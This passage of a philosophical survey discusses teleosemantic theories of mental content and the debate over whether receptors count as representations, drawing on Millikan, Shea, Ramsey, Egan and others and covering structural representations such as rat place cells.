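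Paul Pietroski invented a case to show how much the content Millikan's theory assigns can differ from what an animal perceives. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. The brain state means red on Neander's theory, but on Millikan's it means something like "fewer snorf this way", and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet a living kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, arguing that what causes a representation can differ from what it represents. Otherwise, she says, a tortoise could not represent something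 as food, since it can't see that a thing is nutritious.

### Shea's task functions

Shea's theory covers more sources of function than selection and learning, and it adds a condition on the behaviour itself. A system has a *task function* to produce an outcome if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is *robust*: the system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions.
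2. The outcome is *stabilised*, or somebody designed the system to produce it. An outcome is stabilised if producing it has contributed systematically to the evolutionary success of such systems, to the system's disposition to produce it again through learning, or to the survival of the individual organism.

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until the concentration of a harmful chemical rises, then tumbles and heads off in a random direction. Tumbling often takes it to safety, which helps explain why that individual is still alive and still tumbling. Sources of function can conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a task function by learning, even though the habit is an evolutionary disadvantage. Design also gives a system task functions, but Shea sets it aside as a source of original content because it depends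 on a designer's thoughts. Whether training gives an artificial network such functions is a further question.

For a state to have content, the system must have a task function and also exploit a relation between the state and the world. Shea's example is a machine that moves along a line and stops at a power source at point T. A register r correlates with the machine's distance from the start. The machine subtracts r from a fixed value t to get δ = t − r, which correlates with the distance still to go, and δ controls the wheels. These correlations explain how the machine gets to T from many starting points. If noise disturbs r and the machine stops short, the explanation is that r misrepresented the machine's position.

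The correlation that fixes content must explain success directly, without relying on some further correlation. This favours contents like Millikan's. The frog's neural firing correlates with small dark moving things, but that helps the frog only because such things are often flies, and so food. The behaviour must also be robust. Shea allows that a stereotyped act like the frog's strike can be robust if different inputs produce it and it succeeds in varied circumstances. The behaviour of a bacterium that steers by a single magnetic cue may not be robust, because Shea's definition doesn't count small variations in one cue as different inputs.

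Applied to the frog and the bacterium, the four versions give these results:

| Version | What fixes the content | Frog's cell | Magnetosome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | what selection or learning recruited the state to indicate | small dark mover; also fly, if every mover in the ancestral pond was a fly | magnetic north or oxygen-poor water |
| Neander | what the producing system has the function of responding to | small dark mover | magnetic north |
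| Millikan | what must be so for the consumer's action to succeed | food | oxygen-poor water |
| Shea | the correlation that directly explains success at a task | fly or food | oxygen-poor water, if the behaviour is robust enough |

### Does it matter that the function is indeterminate?

All four versions can accept the same biological facts. They disagree because those facts form a chain. The frog responds to small dark movers to catch flies, it catches flies to eat, and every step helped bring about the selection of its visual system. Manolo Martínez describes the choice as one between two quantities, how often the cell's firing is true and how often a true firing offers a meal. In the earlier numerical example, the firing is true more often if it means "mover" than if it means "fly". But suppose that flies are worth eating and other movers are worthless. Then a true firing offers a meal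 only 80 per cent of the time if it means "mover", but always does if it means "fly". The facts about natural selection don't determine which quantity a theory of content should maximise.

Fodor thought this was fatal to the view. He argued that if flies and small dark moving things always coincided in the frog's pond, a mechanism for catching one was equally a mechanism for catching the other, and we can describe its function either way. The standard reply is that selection *for* a property requires that property to have helped cause the selection, which is why hearts are for pumping and not for thumping. This rules out properties that made no causal difference, but being small and dark and being nutritious both made one, because frogs got fed by detecting small dark moving things.

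In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga distinguishes two sources of indeterminacy. Dragonflies have neurons that fire only when a small target crosses the right part of the visual field in the right direction. The firing sends the dragonfly after the target, which it catches about 95 per cent of the time. *Horizontal* indeterminacy is the distance problem again, here whether the firing represents the mosquito or the light that the mosquito reflects onto the eye. *Vertical* indeterminacy is about which of the mosquito's properties the firing represents, since the mosquito is small, dark and nutritious. Artiga thinks that Millikan's theory solves the horizontal problem because, given that the neurons fired, the catch also required a mosquito but not a pattern of light. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a reason for doubt, which is that a frog can't normally find food unless light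 from the food reaches its eye. The vertical problem remains on either view.

Nicholas Agar proposed that the frog represents all the relevant properties together, as small, dark, moving food. This makes the content determinate, but it is hard to say where the list of properties should end, and Artiga doubts that a dragonfly represents a black, small, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito. A theory can easily make content determinate if it is free to assign any content at all. Neander's example is a theory on which every mental state means "Today is Tuesday."

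Bergman argues that we should accept the indeterminacy as a fact about the frog. Philosophers can't agree even on which content a successful theory ought to assign, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. Words like "tall" and "bald" seem indeterminate but still meaningful. The problem need not spread to human beliefs, because they take part in inferences that narrow their content. In a later paper, *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), Bergman concludes that the vagueness of such words is probably a different phenomenon, but keeps the main claim. A theory can assign a state a limited set of contents, and the state can still set a standard of correctness, help explain behaviour and carry information, as we expect a representation to do.

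This seems right in many cases. If an electrode makes the frog's cell fire in an empty tank, the firing is false whether it means "mover", "fly" or "food". If a fly sets it off, the firing is true on all three readings. The pellet is the exception, because the firing is then true on some readings and false on others, so there is no fact about whether the frog made a mistake. That is a real problem for a theory whose appeal was that it explained error. Artiga adds that many unconscious states in human brains would also be indeterminate, which fits poorly with cognitive science. Bergman's point about inference may not help with these states, because many of them take no part in reasoning.

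### Swampman

Another objection is to making representation depend on history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a freak accident in a swamp that produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks off, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy. But it has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so its parts have no functions, and on most versions of teleosemantics none of its states is about anything. Similarly, a frog formed the same way would snap at flies as other frogs do, but its cells would not represent them. Many people find these conclusions very hard to believe.

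Millikan and Neander reply that representation is a kind whose nature we have to discover, as we discovered the nature of water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O would not be water. Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, explains why they think history matters. Real representational systems resemble one another because they have similar evolutionary histories, which is why scientists can generalise from one to another. Swampman resembles us by accident. Dretske tried to weaken the intuition that Swampman represents things by imagining a copy of his old car, assembled by a storm in a junkyard, whose "fuel gauge" doesn't move. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't broken, though we are tempted to say it is. The comparison is less persuasive for minds, because if Swampman has sensations, as many philosophers would expect, then it presumably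 *seems* to him that he sees something red, and that experience would already be about something.

Richmond grants that Swampman is not a counterexample, but uses him to test what an explanation depends on. We can take something away and check whether the explanation still works, much as neuroscientists remove a brain area to learn what it contributed. If explanations in terms of representation work equally well without the history, they don't depend on it.

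Shea offers a reason to think that history is needed. Suppose that an earthquake in an engineer's workshop accidentally assembles a copy of the machine that travels to T. Before it has done anything, a random event alters the register t, so that the machine now heads for another point, T′. Shea finds nothing in the situation that could settle whether it has failed to reach T or succeeded in reaching T′. But if there is a power source at T and the machine has already recharged there, its visits to T help to explain why it is still running and still disposed to go there. If noise now sends it to T′, it has failed. Shea admits that the example appeals to intuition, and supports it with the more general point that a robust outcome usually has two explanations. The system's internal workings explain how it produces the outcome, and its history explains why.

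On this view Swampman lacks content only briefly. Once his behaviour has helped keep him alive, or feedback has shaped it, his states can be right or wrong. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, had defended a similar position, on which Swampman's states come to have content, but only because there is a causal reason why the structures behind them persist. The reply greatly weakens the objection to the historical view but doesn't remove it, because Swampman's first glance at the swamp is still neither accurate nor inaccurate, though everything in his head is just as it would be in Davidson's.

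### How many receptors represent?

If function and use suffice, representation is very common. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, counts a state as a representation if it stands between a sender, whose function is to produce the state when some condition holds, and a receiver, whose function is to produce some effect when the state occurs. Male sticklebacks, for example, have red bellies in the mating season and attack others that have them. One mechanism in the fish functions to produce a neural state in response to a red belly, and the motor system functions to respond to that state with an attack. The neural state therefore qualifies as a representation, and so do many receptors in insects, plants and bacteria.

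Both sides largely agree that teleosemantics has this consequence, and many critics take it as a reason to reject or amend the theory. Even Millikan says the simplest cases are representations in the way that zero is a number. Artiga holds that they are full representations and can be wrong as plainly as a belief can. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The chemicals that prompt this are also present on living ants, which give off other chemicals that suppress the response. If a living ant fails to produce these, its nestmates carry it out, and on Artiga's view they have misrepresented it as a corpse.

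Shea's robustness condition would exclude many of these cases. Artiga answers that an insect which regularly escapes bats by using the information in its neurons has succeeded at something, even if it has only one way of doing it. More flexibility would make it succeed more often, but Artiga sees no reason why content should require that flexibility. Shea also offers his conditions as sufficient for representation and doesn't claim that they are necessary. Artiga therefore welcomes the abundance of simple representations. In *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, Schulte (2019) replies that the liberal view faces an unanswered challenge about what such content explains.

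## Whether calling a receptor a representation explains anything

The question of what such simple content explains is older than the dispute between liberals and chauvinists. In the mid-1980s William Ramsey was a graduate student in San Diego, where researchers were developing connectionist models, an early kind of artificial neural network. He kept asking how the units in these models functioned as representations, and often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?" His book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) proposed that most of these units, and most of the receptors that neuroscientists describe as representing things, only pass causes along.

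### The job description challenge

Suppose a biologist claims that a structure is a pump, but we learn that it only absorbs a chemical. Then it is a sponge, because a pump has to move something from one place to another. Ramsey uses this example in the book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, to argue that anyone who finds representations in a brain or a computer must describe what the state does there, and that this role must be recognisable as that of a representation.

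A compass shows why this is difficult. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, and that dependence gives it its content. But the needle serves as a representation because someone reads it to find the way, and a person could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that anyone reads compasses. A brain has no reader inside it, and an imagined one would need beliefs and goals of its own, and therefore more representations. So we have to replace the reader with a mindless process that still amounts to using a brain state as a stand-in for something. Requiring only that the state affect something further along is too weak, because almost any cause meets that requirement.

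In Millikan's account, a consumer treats a state as indicating something, but Ramsey thinks it is unclear what this involves when the consumer is just another part of the brain. Dretske does describe the state's role in purely causal terms, but Ramsey sees no reason to call that role representing.

Ramsey's challenge is to show that describing a thing as having representations helps us understand what it does, though Ramsey admits that deciding this takes some judgement. We can always describe a thing this way, and could even say that a rock believes it should stay still. We also never strictly need to, since physics could in principle describe everything. Ward has since extended the challenge to states that guide action.

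### Edge cells and flytraps

Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) that respond selectively to edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists commonly say that these cells represent edges. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* (2018) reconstructs the rule that Ramsey finds behind this practice, which is that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. The rule also implies that a Venus flytrap's closing represents the insects that trigger it.

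The flytrap catches insects by closing a leaf on them. When an insect bends one of the trap's sensory hairs, the hair produces a local change in voltage called a receptor potential. According to *Receptor Response in Venus's Fly Trap*, this change always comes before the action potential, a pulse that spreads over the surface of the trap before the trap closes. *remembering plants* describes how the trap shuts only if a second touch follows the first within twenty seconds, which plausibly saves the plant from wasting energy on things it can't eat.

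This account explains how the trap closes and why it waits for a second touch. We could add that the pulse represents an insect, or an object of a certain size, but it is hard to see what this would help us predict or understand. Ramsey draws the same conclusion about the edge cells. They respond to a stimulus and influence other cells, so we could call them relays without explaining any less. Sprevak, reviewing the book, compares such representations to wheels that do not turn anything.

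In outline, and following Rupert's reconstruction, the argument has three steps:

1. Causal theories count a receptor as a representation because it depends reliably on some condition, perhaps with a function added.
2. Many things that represent nothing meet the same requirement. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature, the firing pin of a gun to the trigger, and iron, by rusting, to water and oxygen.
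3. So meeting the requirement doesn't make something a representation, and if a receptor helps to explain behaviour by meeting it, it doesn't do so *as* a representation.

This is the trivialisation objection. Even a purely mechanical account of some mental capacity, meant to do without representations, would surely include internal states that respond to particular inputs. The permissive rule counts those states as representations, which makes the account representational. Ramsey thinks the claim that minds work by representing should be an interesting empirical claim that might turn out false. If every alternative counts as a version of that claim, no research could refute it.

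Ramsey compares the situation to astronomy after Copernicus. In Ptolemy's system, a solid sphere kept the stars in position as they circled the Earth. Copernicus explained their apparent motion by the Earth's rotation, which made the sphere unnecessary, but he and others kept it. Similarly, Ramsey argues, representations had a real explanatory role in older computational theories of the mind, above all as parts of internal models, and newer theories kept the word even though nothing in them has that role. The newer theories may still be largely correct once they are redescribed. But they would differ less from behaviourism than most people suppose, since behaviourists such as Hull also posited internal states between stimulus and response.

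### Why being selected for covariation may not be enough

Dretske's later theory seems to offer a reply. The cricket's AN2 neuron has its role because it indicated bats, whereas rust has no role that it acquired in a comparable way.

Ramsey objects that a component can be in a system because of a lawful dependence without having the job of carrying information. Someone who plants a tree for shade relies on the shade's dependence on the tree, but the tree isn't there to carry information. The cricket's AN2 neuron can be described the same way. Escaping is useful only when a bat is near, so selection will favour a neuron that fires at those times and starts the turn. Its job need only be to start the turn at the right moment. Ganson describes the job of a sensory receptor's signals as coordinating what an organism does with conditions around it. That describes AN2 reasonably well, but a firing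 pin has a similar job, since gunsmiths put it there to coordinate the shot with the pull of the trigger.

Rupert replies to Ramsey's tree example that Dretske used words like "tell" only informally, and that the theory concerns internal states that learning connects to behaviour. Suppose a hot person has an internal state that responds to coolness, among other things. The person moves under a tree while the state is active, and the relief strengthens the connection between that state and moving into shade. On Dretske's theory, the state comes to represent coolness, and it may later contribute to a decision to plant another tree. This answers Ramsey's example, because a tree isn't an internal state that learning has connected to behaviour. The reply doesn't cover the cricket, whose connection is innate, and it leaves open why learning should turn a trigger into a representation when selection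 doesn't.

Ramsey's other objection is that something can fail at its function without being wrong about anything, as a heart does when it stops. *representing plants* (2017) makes the opposing case. A doorbell's job is to ring when someone pushes the button, so if a short circuit rings it, the bell misrepresents the button as pushed. By the same reasoning, the flytrap's hairs represent an object on the leaf because their job is to respond to one. The doorbell example is persuasive partly because somebody hears the bell and goes to the door expecting a visitor. But the flytrap is like a doorbell in an empty house, which seems merely faulty when a short circuit rings it.

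### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin turn this gap between malfunction and error into a general objection. They are enactivists, who understand basic cognition as interaction between an organism and its surroundings. They hold that a state has content only if it has conditions of satisfaction, which specify how things must be for the state to be correct. Covariation can't be right or wrong, so it doesn't provide such conditions. The *hard problem of content* is to explain where these conditions come from, using only what natural science recognises.

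Hutto and Myin deny that biological functions solve the problem. Selection can explain why animals respond as they do to natural signs of food or danger, but on their view these responses don't involve taking things to be one way rather than another. They hold that a frog could hunt flies all its life without representing anything, and that content begins with language.

Piccinini, in *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, replies that this proves too much. If natural materials can't produce content in a frog, Hutto and Myin must explain how those materials produce it in a speaker, and their own argument seems to rule out any such explanation. In the discussion that follows, a commentator defends Dretske by adding that selection needs only information to work on, so no content has to exist beforehand.

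The commentator is right that the theory isn't circular. Hutto and Myin can accept this and still ask why selection should add truth and falsity rather than just a well-timed response. A follower of Millikan would answer that a state's correctness condition is whatever had to hold for the response to succeed in the past. The two sides disagree about whether this explains correctness or uses the word in a new way, and neither has a neutral test. But Piccinini's objection shows that the hard problem can't count against receptors alone, since it arises for sentences too.

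Another demand is that content distinguish between ways of thinking of the same thing. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, yet someone can believe that Hesperus appears in the evening and deny that Phosphorus does. Nothing in the frog's cell corresponds to this. Rupert suggests that the explanation may lie in the vehicles, the internal symbols that carry the content. The person could have two symbols for one planet, each with its own connections to other symbols, and could therefore refuse an invitation to see "Hesperus" at dawn. If so, a theory of content doesn't need to explain the difference.

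### Putting the receptor back into its system

Rupert also argues against the trivialisation objection. Electrostatic forces play a part in the transcription of DNA, and they are also at work nearly everywhere else. If a relation that occurs everywhere could not play a distinctive role anywhere, the concepts of every science except fundamental physics would be illegitimate, including those of molecular biology. Ramsey replied, in correspondence that Rupert reports, that receptors pass on causes in a brain just as they do in systems that plainly represent nothing. His worry is about this shared role, not about how common the relation is.

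That moves the dispute to what receptors do in brains, where Rupert has a better case. The flytrap's pulse can only help to close the trap, but an edge cell isn't tied to one response. Its activity is an early step in a long process that builds a partial visual model of the scene. People can see a table because they can see edges, and they can then put a coffee cup on the table or push it against the door to keep out an intruder. The cell contributes to both actions by tracking an edge.

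Cognitive science also describes much of the behaviour it explains in terms of that behaviour's relation to things outside the body. Suppose one of a person's internal units covaries with the presence of an acquaintance, John, and contributes to the person's saying "Hi, John" and handing him the thing he asked to borrow last week. To explain why all this behaviour is directed at John, we have to mention the unit's relation to him. If the person one day says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom, we could conclude that the unit had meant "John or Tom" all along. Rupert compares this conclusion to over-fitting in statistics. The wider content fits the behaviour observed so far, but it will probably do worse at predicting what the person does next. Rupert's response to the disjunction problem is new because he chooses between contents by how well they predict behaviour, not by how well the state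 indicates its causes.

Rupert's defence requires a system that behaves intelligently and uses distinctively cognitive processes, so what a receptor does on its own doesn't count towards making it a mental representation. The flytrap's hairs don't qualify, and the frog's cell is doubtful. Much depends on what counts as a cognitive process. One of Rupert's examples is backpropagation of error, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, so a unit in such a network might qualify more easily than a cell in a frog. The edge example also partly supports Ramsey, since the cell is most convincing as a representation when we describe it as helping to build a model. Rupert claims only to have removed an objection in principle, and whether human minds contain such representations still needs research.

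### Akagi's proposal

Akagi points out that scientists don't say that firing pins represent triggers, as they would if they followed the permissive rule. Akagi therefore suggests that they follow a narrower rule and ascribe receptor representations only to systems that they construe as organisms. To construe a system as an organism is to see it as one, much as we can see an ambiguous drawing as a duck or as a rabbit. On Akagi's definition, people do this when they attribute goals and behaviour to the system, believe that the behaviour promotes the goals, and believe that mechanisms inside the system produce the behaviour. A state then represents a condition if the condition reliably causes the state and the state belongs to one of those mechanisms.

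The goals help narrow the content. A frog needs to eat, and flies matter to that goal while small metal pellets don't, so we say that the cell represents a fly even though a pellet also sets it off. The rule also predicts borderline cases. Herbert was a robot that collected soda cans around a laboratory at MIT in the 1980s. People will say that Herbert represents cans to about the extent that they are willing to say it has goals. Few of us see a gun as having goals, so we don't say that its firing pin represents anything. Plants are harder to construe as organisms than animals are, so the flytrap, oddly, may not count as an organism in Akagi's sense even though it is one.

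When an edge cell fires, it both marks a boundary in the animal's surroundings and consumes glucose. Akagi also says that the purpose of calling the cell a representation of an edge is to pick out the first description, which connects the cell with what the animal is trying to do.

This is a plausible account of how scientists talk, but it describes the people who ascribe representations, not the cells. Akagi says the proposal is compatible with a deeper theory that justifies the ascriptions and with one that doesn't, so it leaves open whether the content is real. Anything arbitrary in how we attribute goals also carries over to the proposal. Akagi mentions a driver who says his navigation device is trying to kill him by sending him down dangerous back roads, and grants that people differ in how readily they attribute goals this way, for reasons nobody has worked out. A rule for when people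 feel comfortable using the word "representation" doesn't answer Ramsey's question of which job makes a state a representation.

### Is the dispute about a word?

Piccinini suspects that the dispute is only about a word. Hutto and Myin dislike cognitive scientists calling certain states representations, but he thinks the scientists could call the states "schmepresentations" and carry on. A commentator on *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* similarly objects that Ramsey holds neuroscientists to a stronger notion of representation than their own, which is roughly that of an indicator.

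Hutto answers that whatever we call these states, we still have to ask whether they have content. A scientist who gives up correctness conditions keeps only the word "representation", and it would matter to the field if much of cognition turned out to have no content.

The complaint that calling a receptor a representation explains nothing is fair when a paper uses "represents" to mean only "correlates with", because replacing the word with that phrase would lose nothing. An author who defends the word as shorthand can't then explain an animal's error by saying that its brain misrepresented something. Nor can the paper count as evidence that minds work by representing, in any sense that a behaviourist would have denied. Scientists who want to make either claim are in a dispute about more than terminology.

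### Content as a gloss

Other philosophers ask what scientists gain by describing a state as a representation, rather than what makes it one. Frances Egan is the main defender of this approach. She argues that the scientific theory proper describes brain activity in non-representational terms, typically by stating a mathematical function that some mechanism computes. Egan calls statements about what the activity represents a *gloss* on that theory. They help scientists communicate, and they connect the mathematics to the capacity the theory was meant to explain, such as seeing.

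A simplified edge cell shows the difference. Suppose that the cell adds up the light at three points on the left of its patch of the visual field, subtracts the light at three points on the right, and fires at a rate r that is proportional to the result, or not at all if the result is negative:

r = max(0, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)).

If the light is 9 at each point on the left and 2 at each point on the right, r is 27 − 6 = 21. If the light is even, r is 0 however bright it is. The formula describes everything the cell computes without mentioning objects or their edges. The gloss "it detects the edges of objects" explains why computing this function is useful for seeing, since objects often produce sharp contrasts at their edges. In surroundings where shadows produced nearly all the sharp contrasts, the formula would be the same, but a different gloss would be more helpful.

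On this view, the cell's activity and the function it computes are real, but "edge of an object" is not a further property of the cell. The content we assign to a cell depends partly on what we want to explain, so the frog's cell has no hidden content to discover. Someone who studies feeding might say the frog's cell represents "fly", while someone who studies the retina might say "small dark mover".

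Richmond, in *What is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, groups Rosa Cao with Egan as a deflationist, someone who gives a sparse account of representation that makes it relative to our interests. Ward lists Cao among the philosophers who hold that a state represents only if it plays a particular functional role. A view that combines these positions is more realist than Egan's, because whether a state plays the role would be a fact about the system, even if our interests helped determine what we say it represents.

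### Representation as a way of modelling

Richmond proposes that representational explanations let us take a structure from one domain and use it as a model of another. Most philosophers instead assume, without arguing for it, that these explanations work by attributing a special property to part of the brain.

The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device of bronze gears, calculated the positions of heavenly bodies. Researchers make sense of one part, a pin that moves in a slot, by saying that it represents an irregularity in the Moon's motion. In effect they use the Moon's motion as a model of the gears. Neuroscientists do the same when they say that an area of the brain represents faces. As Richmond puts it, "We use the environment to model the brain." Whether something is a face depends in certain ways on its shapes and edges, and scientists use those dependences as a model of the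 steps by which the brain gets from visual input to a judgement.

The account leads to sensible answers in some real disputes. The firing of cells in the hippocampus correlates with an animal's location and with the direction it is about to turn. The correlation with direction turned out to exist only because animals drift to one side as they prepare to turn. Location therefore makes the better model, and we should say that the cells represent location. On this account, "misrepresentation" is a label for cases that depart from the pattern we are trying to explain. We can set these cases aside, as we do when someone is tired or distracted, or study them when they are informative, such as when people see faces in electrical outlets.

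Richmond calls this a realist view, because the neurons are real and the models are true or false of the brain's causal structure. Richmond argues that neuroscience can do without a property of being a representation. In the same way, an ecologist can truthfully explain a change in fish populations by a loss of trees, even though biologists doubt that any one thing makes something a tree. But this is realism about the brain, and it leaves open whether content is real. Richmond also warns against turning the account into a theory of what representation is. One person's hippocampus would make an excellent model of another's, so on such a theory each would represent the other.

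Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend the scientists' liberal usage on different grounds. They argue that nobody yet knows which properties of neural activity will help explain cognition, and that few can be ruled out in advance. They therefore resist Ramsey's proposal to exclude mere detectors from the start. This is a good reason to leave the usage alone for now, but it leaves open whether content is real and what we would gain by calling a detector a representation if the detector turned out to matter.

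### Does the content do any explaining?

These accounts explain why scientists talk about content, but they also concede much of Ramsey's argument. If content is a gloss or a modelling aid, the explanation seems to come from the underlying causal account. Dretske illustrated the general worry with an opera singer whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant.

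We can test the worry by trying to explain a case without the word "representation". Suppose a person steps over a shadow on the floor as if it were a ledge. The representational explanation is that the person's visual system misrepresented the shadow as the edge of an object. Without the word, we can say that the shadow activated cells that are normally active when there is such an edge, and that later stages of processing responded as they do to an edge. This second explanation seems to leave nothing out. It omits no cause, so content isn't an additional cause alongside the cells' activity.

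But the replacement still mentions edges. A description of the electrical events alone would explain how the leg moved, but not why the movement counted as stepping over a ledge, or why the same person would have put a foot on the ledge if they had wanted to climb it. To explain that, we also need to know how the cells relate to things outside the body and how the rest of the system uses their activity. Ramsey can say that this is only covariation and use, while a defender of content can say that this is what "content" was meant to describe.

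The more ways a system can use a state, the more we gain by calling that state a representation. We can describe the flytrap more briefly without the word, by saying that two hairs bent and the trap closed. For an edge cell, we would have to list separately how its activity contributes to reaching, climbing, recognising a table and barring a door, and the list would soon become unmanageable. Saying that the cell represents an edge lets us predict something about all of these at once. The philosophers' frog, with one cell and one response, is closer to the flytrap.

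## The view that representation needs an internal model

Ramsey objects to calling receptors representations, but he accepts that other internal states do represent things. One of his examples is a toy car that steers itself along an S-shaped road. As the car rolls forward, a rudder traces an S-shaped groove inside the car and turns the wheels. The groove guides the car because it has the same shape as the road, so it can stand in for the road much as a map does for a driver. Nothing on the road triggers the groove the way an insect triggers the flytrap's hairs.

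Philosophers call states that work in this way *structural representations*. Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* (2026) uses the name *structuralism* for the view that these are the clearest cases of representation because the system uses their structure. Structuralists hope to answer critics like Hutto and Myin without accepting that every receptor represents something.

In 1943, before the dispute began, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an animal might carry a "small-scale model" of its surroundings in its head, try out actions on the model and pick the best one before doing anything. Morgan (2013) stresses in *Representations gone mental* that Craik did not think such a model had to look like what it modelled. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like a tide but worked in the same way in certain respects.

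### When one structure matches another

A city map shares neither the city's size nor its materials. It shares a pattern of relations, since points that are further apart on the map stand for places that are further apart in the city. To state this exactly, let v₁, v₂, … be the vehicles and V a relation between them, and let h₁, h₂, … be the things they might represent and H a relation between those. There is a *structural correspondence* if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things so that, for every pair i and j,

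V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

In words, V holds between two vehicles exactly when H holds between the things that f assigns to them. Suppose a railway map has three dots, a, b and c, with lines joining a to b and b to c. The function f assigns them the stations A, B and C, V is "a line joins them", and H is "trains run directly between them". The correspondence holds if trains run directly between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C. If a direct service between A and C opens, the correspondence fails until someone adds a line between a and c.

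Such correspondences are very easy to find. If you pair three pebbles with the three stations in any way you like, and let V be the relation that holds between two pebbles exactly when trains run directly between their stations, the formula is true of the pebbles, even though they represent nothing. The problem remains with more natural relations. Morgan notes that the New York subway map might match the connections among some group of neurons in your brain. *Structural and indicator representations* (Nirshberg and Shapiro 2020) gives the example of a rough map of a small town, which might also fit an amusement park or the floor plan of an office. Everything also has the same structure as itself, but few things represent themselves.

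Structuralists therefore add that the system must *exploit* the correspondence, meaning that the system's success at some task must depend on the correspondence. The subway map represents the subway because passengers use it to get around. Ramsey at one point suggests instead that what an internal model is about depends on which capacity scientists are trying to explain. Morgan objects that rats' internal maps would then not have been about anything in particular until scientists studied rats. The exploitation requirement avoids this result, because rats use their maps whether or not anyone is studying rats.

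Paweł Gładziejewski has proposed a more demanding account. A vehicle is a structural representation of a target if four conditions hold:

1. The vehicle and the target have similar structures.
2. The system exploits this similarity to guide what it does about the target.
3. The system can use the vehicle while it is out of contact with the target.
4. The system can detect errors in the vehicle.

Gładziejewski takes these conditions from ordinary maps. We can use a map at home to plan a trip to a distant city, and if the map keeps getting us lost, we conclude that it is wrong.

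### Place cells

The structuralists' favourite example comes from the rat's hippocampus. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported cells there that each fire mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. Individually, these *place cells* look like receptors, since being in a certain place triggers each of them, but structuralists are interested in how the cells are related to one another.

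Cells that stand for nearby places tend to activate each other, wherever they lie in the hippocampus. This is a structural correspondence in which V is the cells' tendency to activate each other and H is the nearness of the places. The cells' physical arrangement doesn't form a picture of the rat's surroundings, since two cells that lie side by side are hardly more likely to stand for neighbouring places than two cells chosen at random.

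Before a rat runs along a path, the cells that will fire on the way sometimes fire in the same order while the rat is still at the start. This is called *preplay*. Shea's example assumes that rats use it to choose between routes by picking the shortest sequence. If one route to some food passes through two places and another through three, the first produces a sequence of four cells, counting the start and the food, and the second a sequence of five. If linked cells always stand for neighbouring places, a mechanism that picks the shorter sequence also picks the shorter route.

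Suppose that two cells become linked although a wall separates their places. The shortest sequence might then run through the wall, and the rat would set off on a route it couldn't complete. Every cell would still fire in its own place, so the causal matching of each cell would be as good as before, and only the relations between the cells would be wrong. If rats do choose routes in this way, we can't explain their success or their mistakes by treating the place cells as a collection of separate receptors.

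### Are receptors maps too?

Morgan argues that receptors qualify as structural representations once that term is defined precisely. The argument starts from an account by the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, whom Ramsey cites as a structuralist. Gallistel sets three conditions. The structure of a brain process must match that of something outside the brain, causal influence from outside must maintain the match, and the process must guide how the animal behaves towards that thing. Dretske's account of a recruited indicator is almost the same but does not mention structure.

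Morgan replies that receptors have structure too. Fruit flies have neurons whose firing rate varies with air temperature, so relations between firing rates match relations between temperatures. A receptor with only two states has a simpler structure, but still has one. Morgan argues that the oil light on a car's dashboard likewise makes fewer distinctions than the fuel gauge but is still a measuring instrument.

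Circadian clocks, the internal rhythms that keep organisms, including plants, in step with day and night, meet both Gallistel's conditions and Dretske's. A Somalian cavefish whose ancestors lived without sunlight for millions of years has a "clock" with a period of 47 hours. This clock no longer responds to any outside cycle that the fish's behaviour has to follow, and it fails both sets of conditions. Morgan takes such cases to show that the two theories describe the same thing.

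Nirshberg and Shapiro reach a similar conclusion by imagining a series of springs in a weighing scale. The first spring stretches by a centimetre for each full gram hung on it and ignores anything in between. Its lengths match weights coarsely, but well enough for a grocer. The next spring responds only to every second gram, and later springs are coarser still. The last has only two lengths, one for weights below 100 kilograms and one for everything else, which makes it an on-off switch. No step in the series looks like the point at which structure disappears, so Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that an indicator is just a limiting case of a structural representation. Maley also compares structural representations with measuring instruments in the forthcoming *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, arguing that structural representations are nothing more than analog representations,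 of which a liquid thermometer is a typical example.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) make the best-known attempt to distinguish the two in *Structural representations*. They describe structural similarity as the "fuel of success" for a system that uses it. They imagine a thermostat whose metal strip has a different shape at each temperature, but with the shapes out of order, so that the shape for 33° is more like the shape for 17° than the shape for 34°. The thermostat will still work if each shape switches the furnace on or off correctly. It needs each shape to match a temperature, but it doesn't need the relations between shapes to match those between temperatures.

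Nirshberg and Shapiro answer that a structure can be present without being visible. If the middle four cells of a four-by-four grid are active, the pattern looks like a square. If we moved all sixteen cells into a single row, the pattern would no longer look like a square, but later processes could still treat the same cells as neighbours. This is a good point about the grid, where later processes depend on which cells count as neighbours. It doesn't help with the thermostat, because no part of the thermostat needs to treat 33° as closer to 34° than to 17°.

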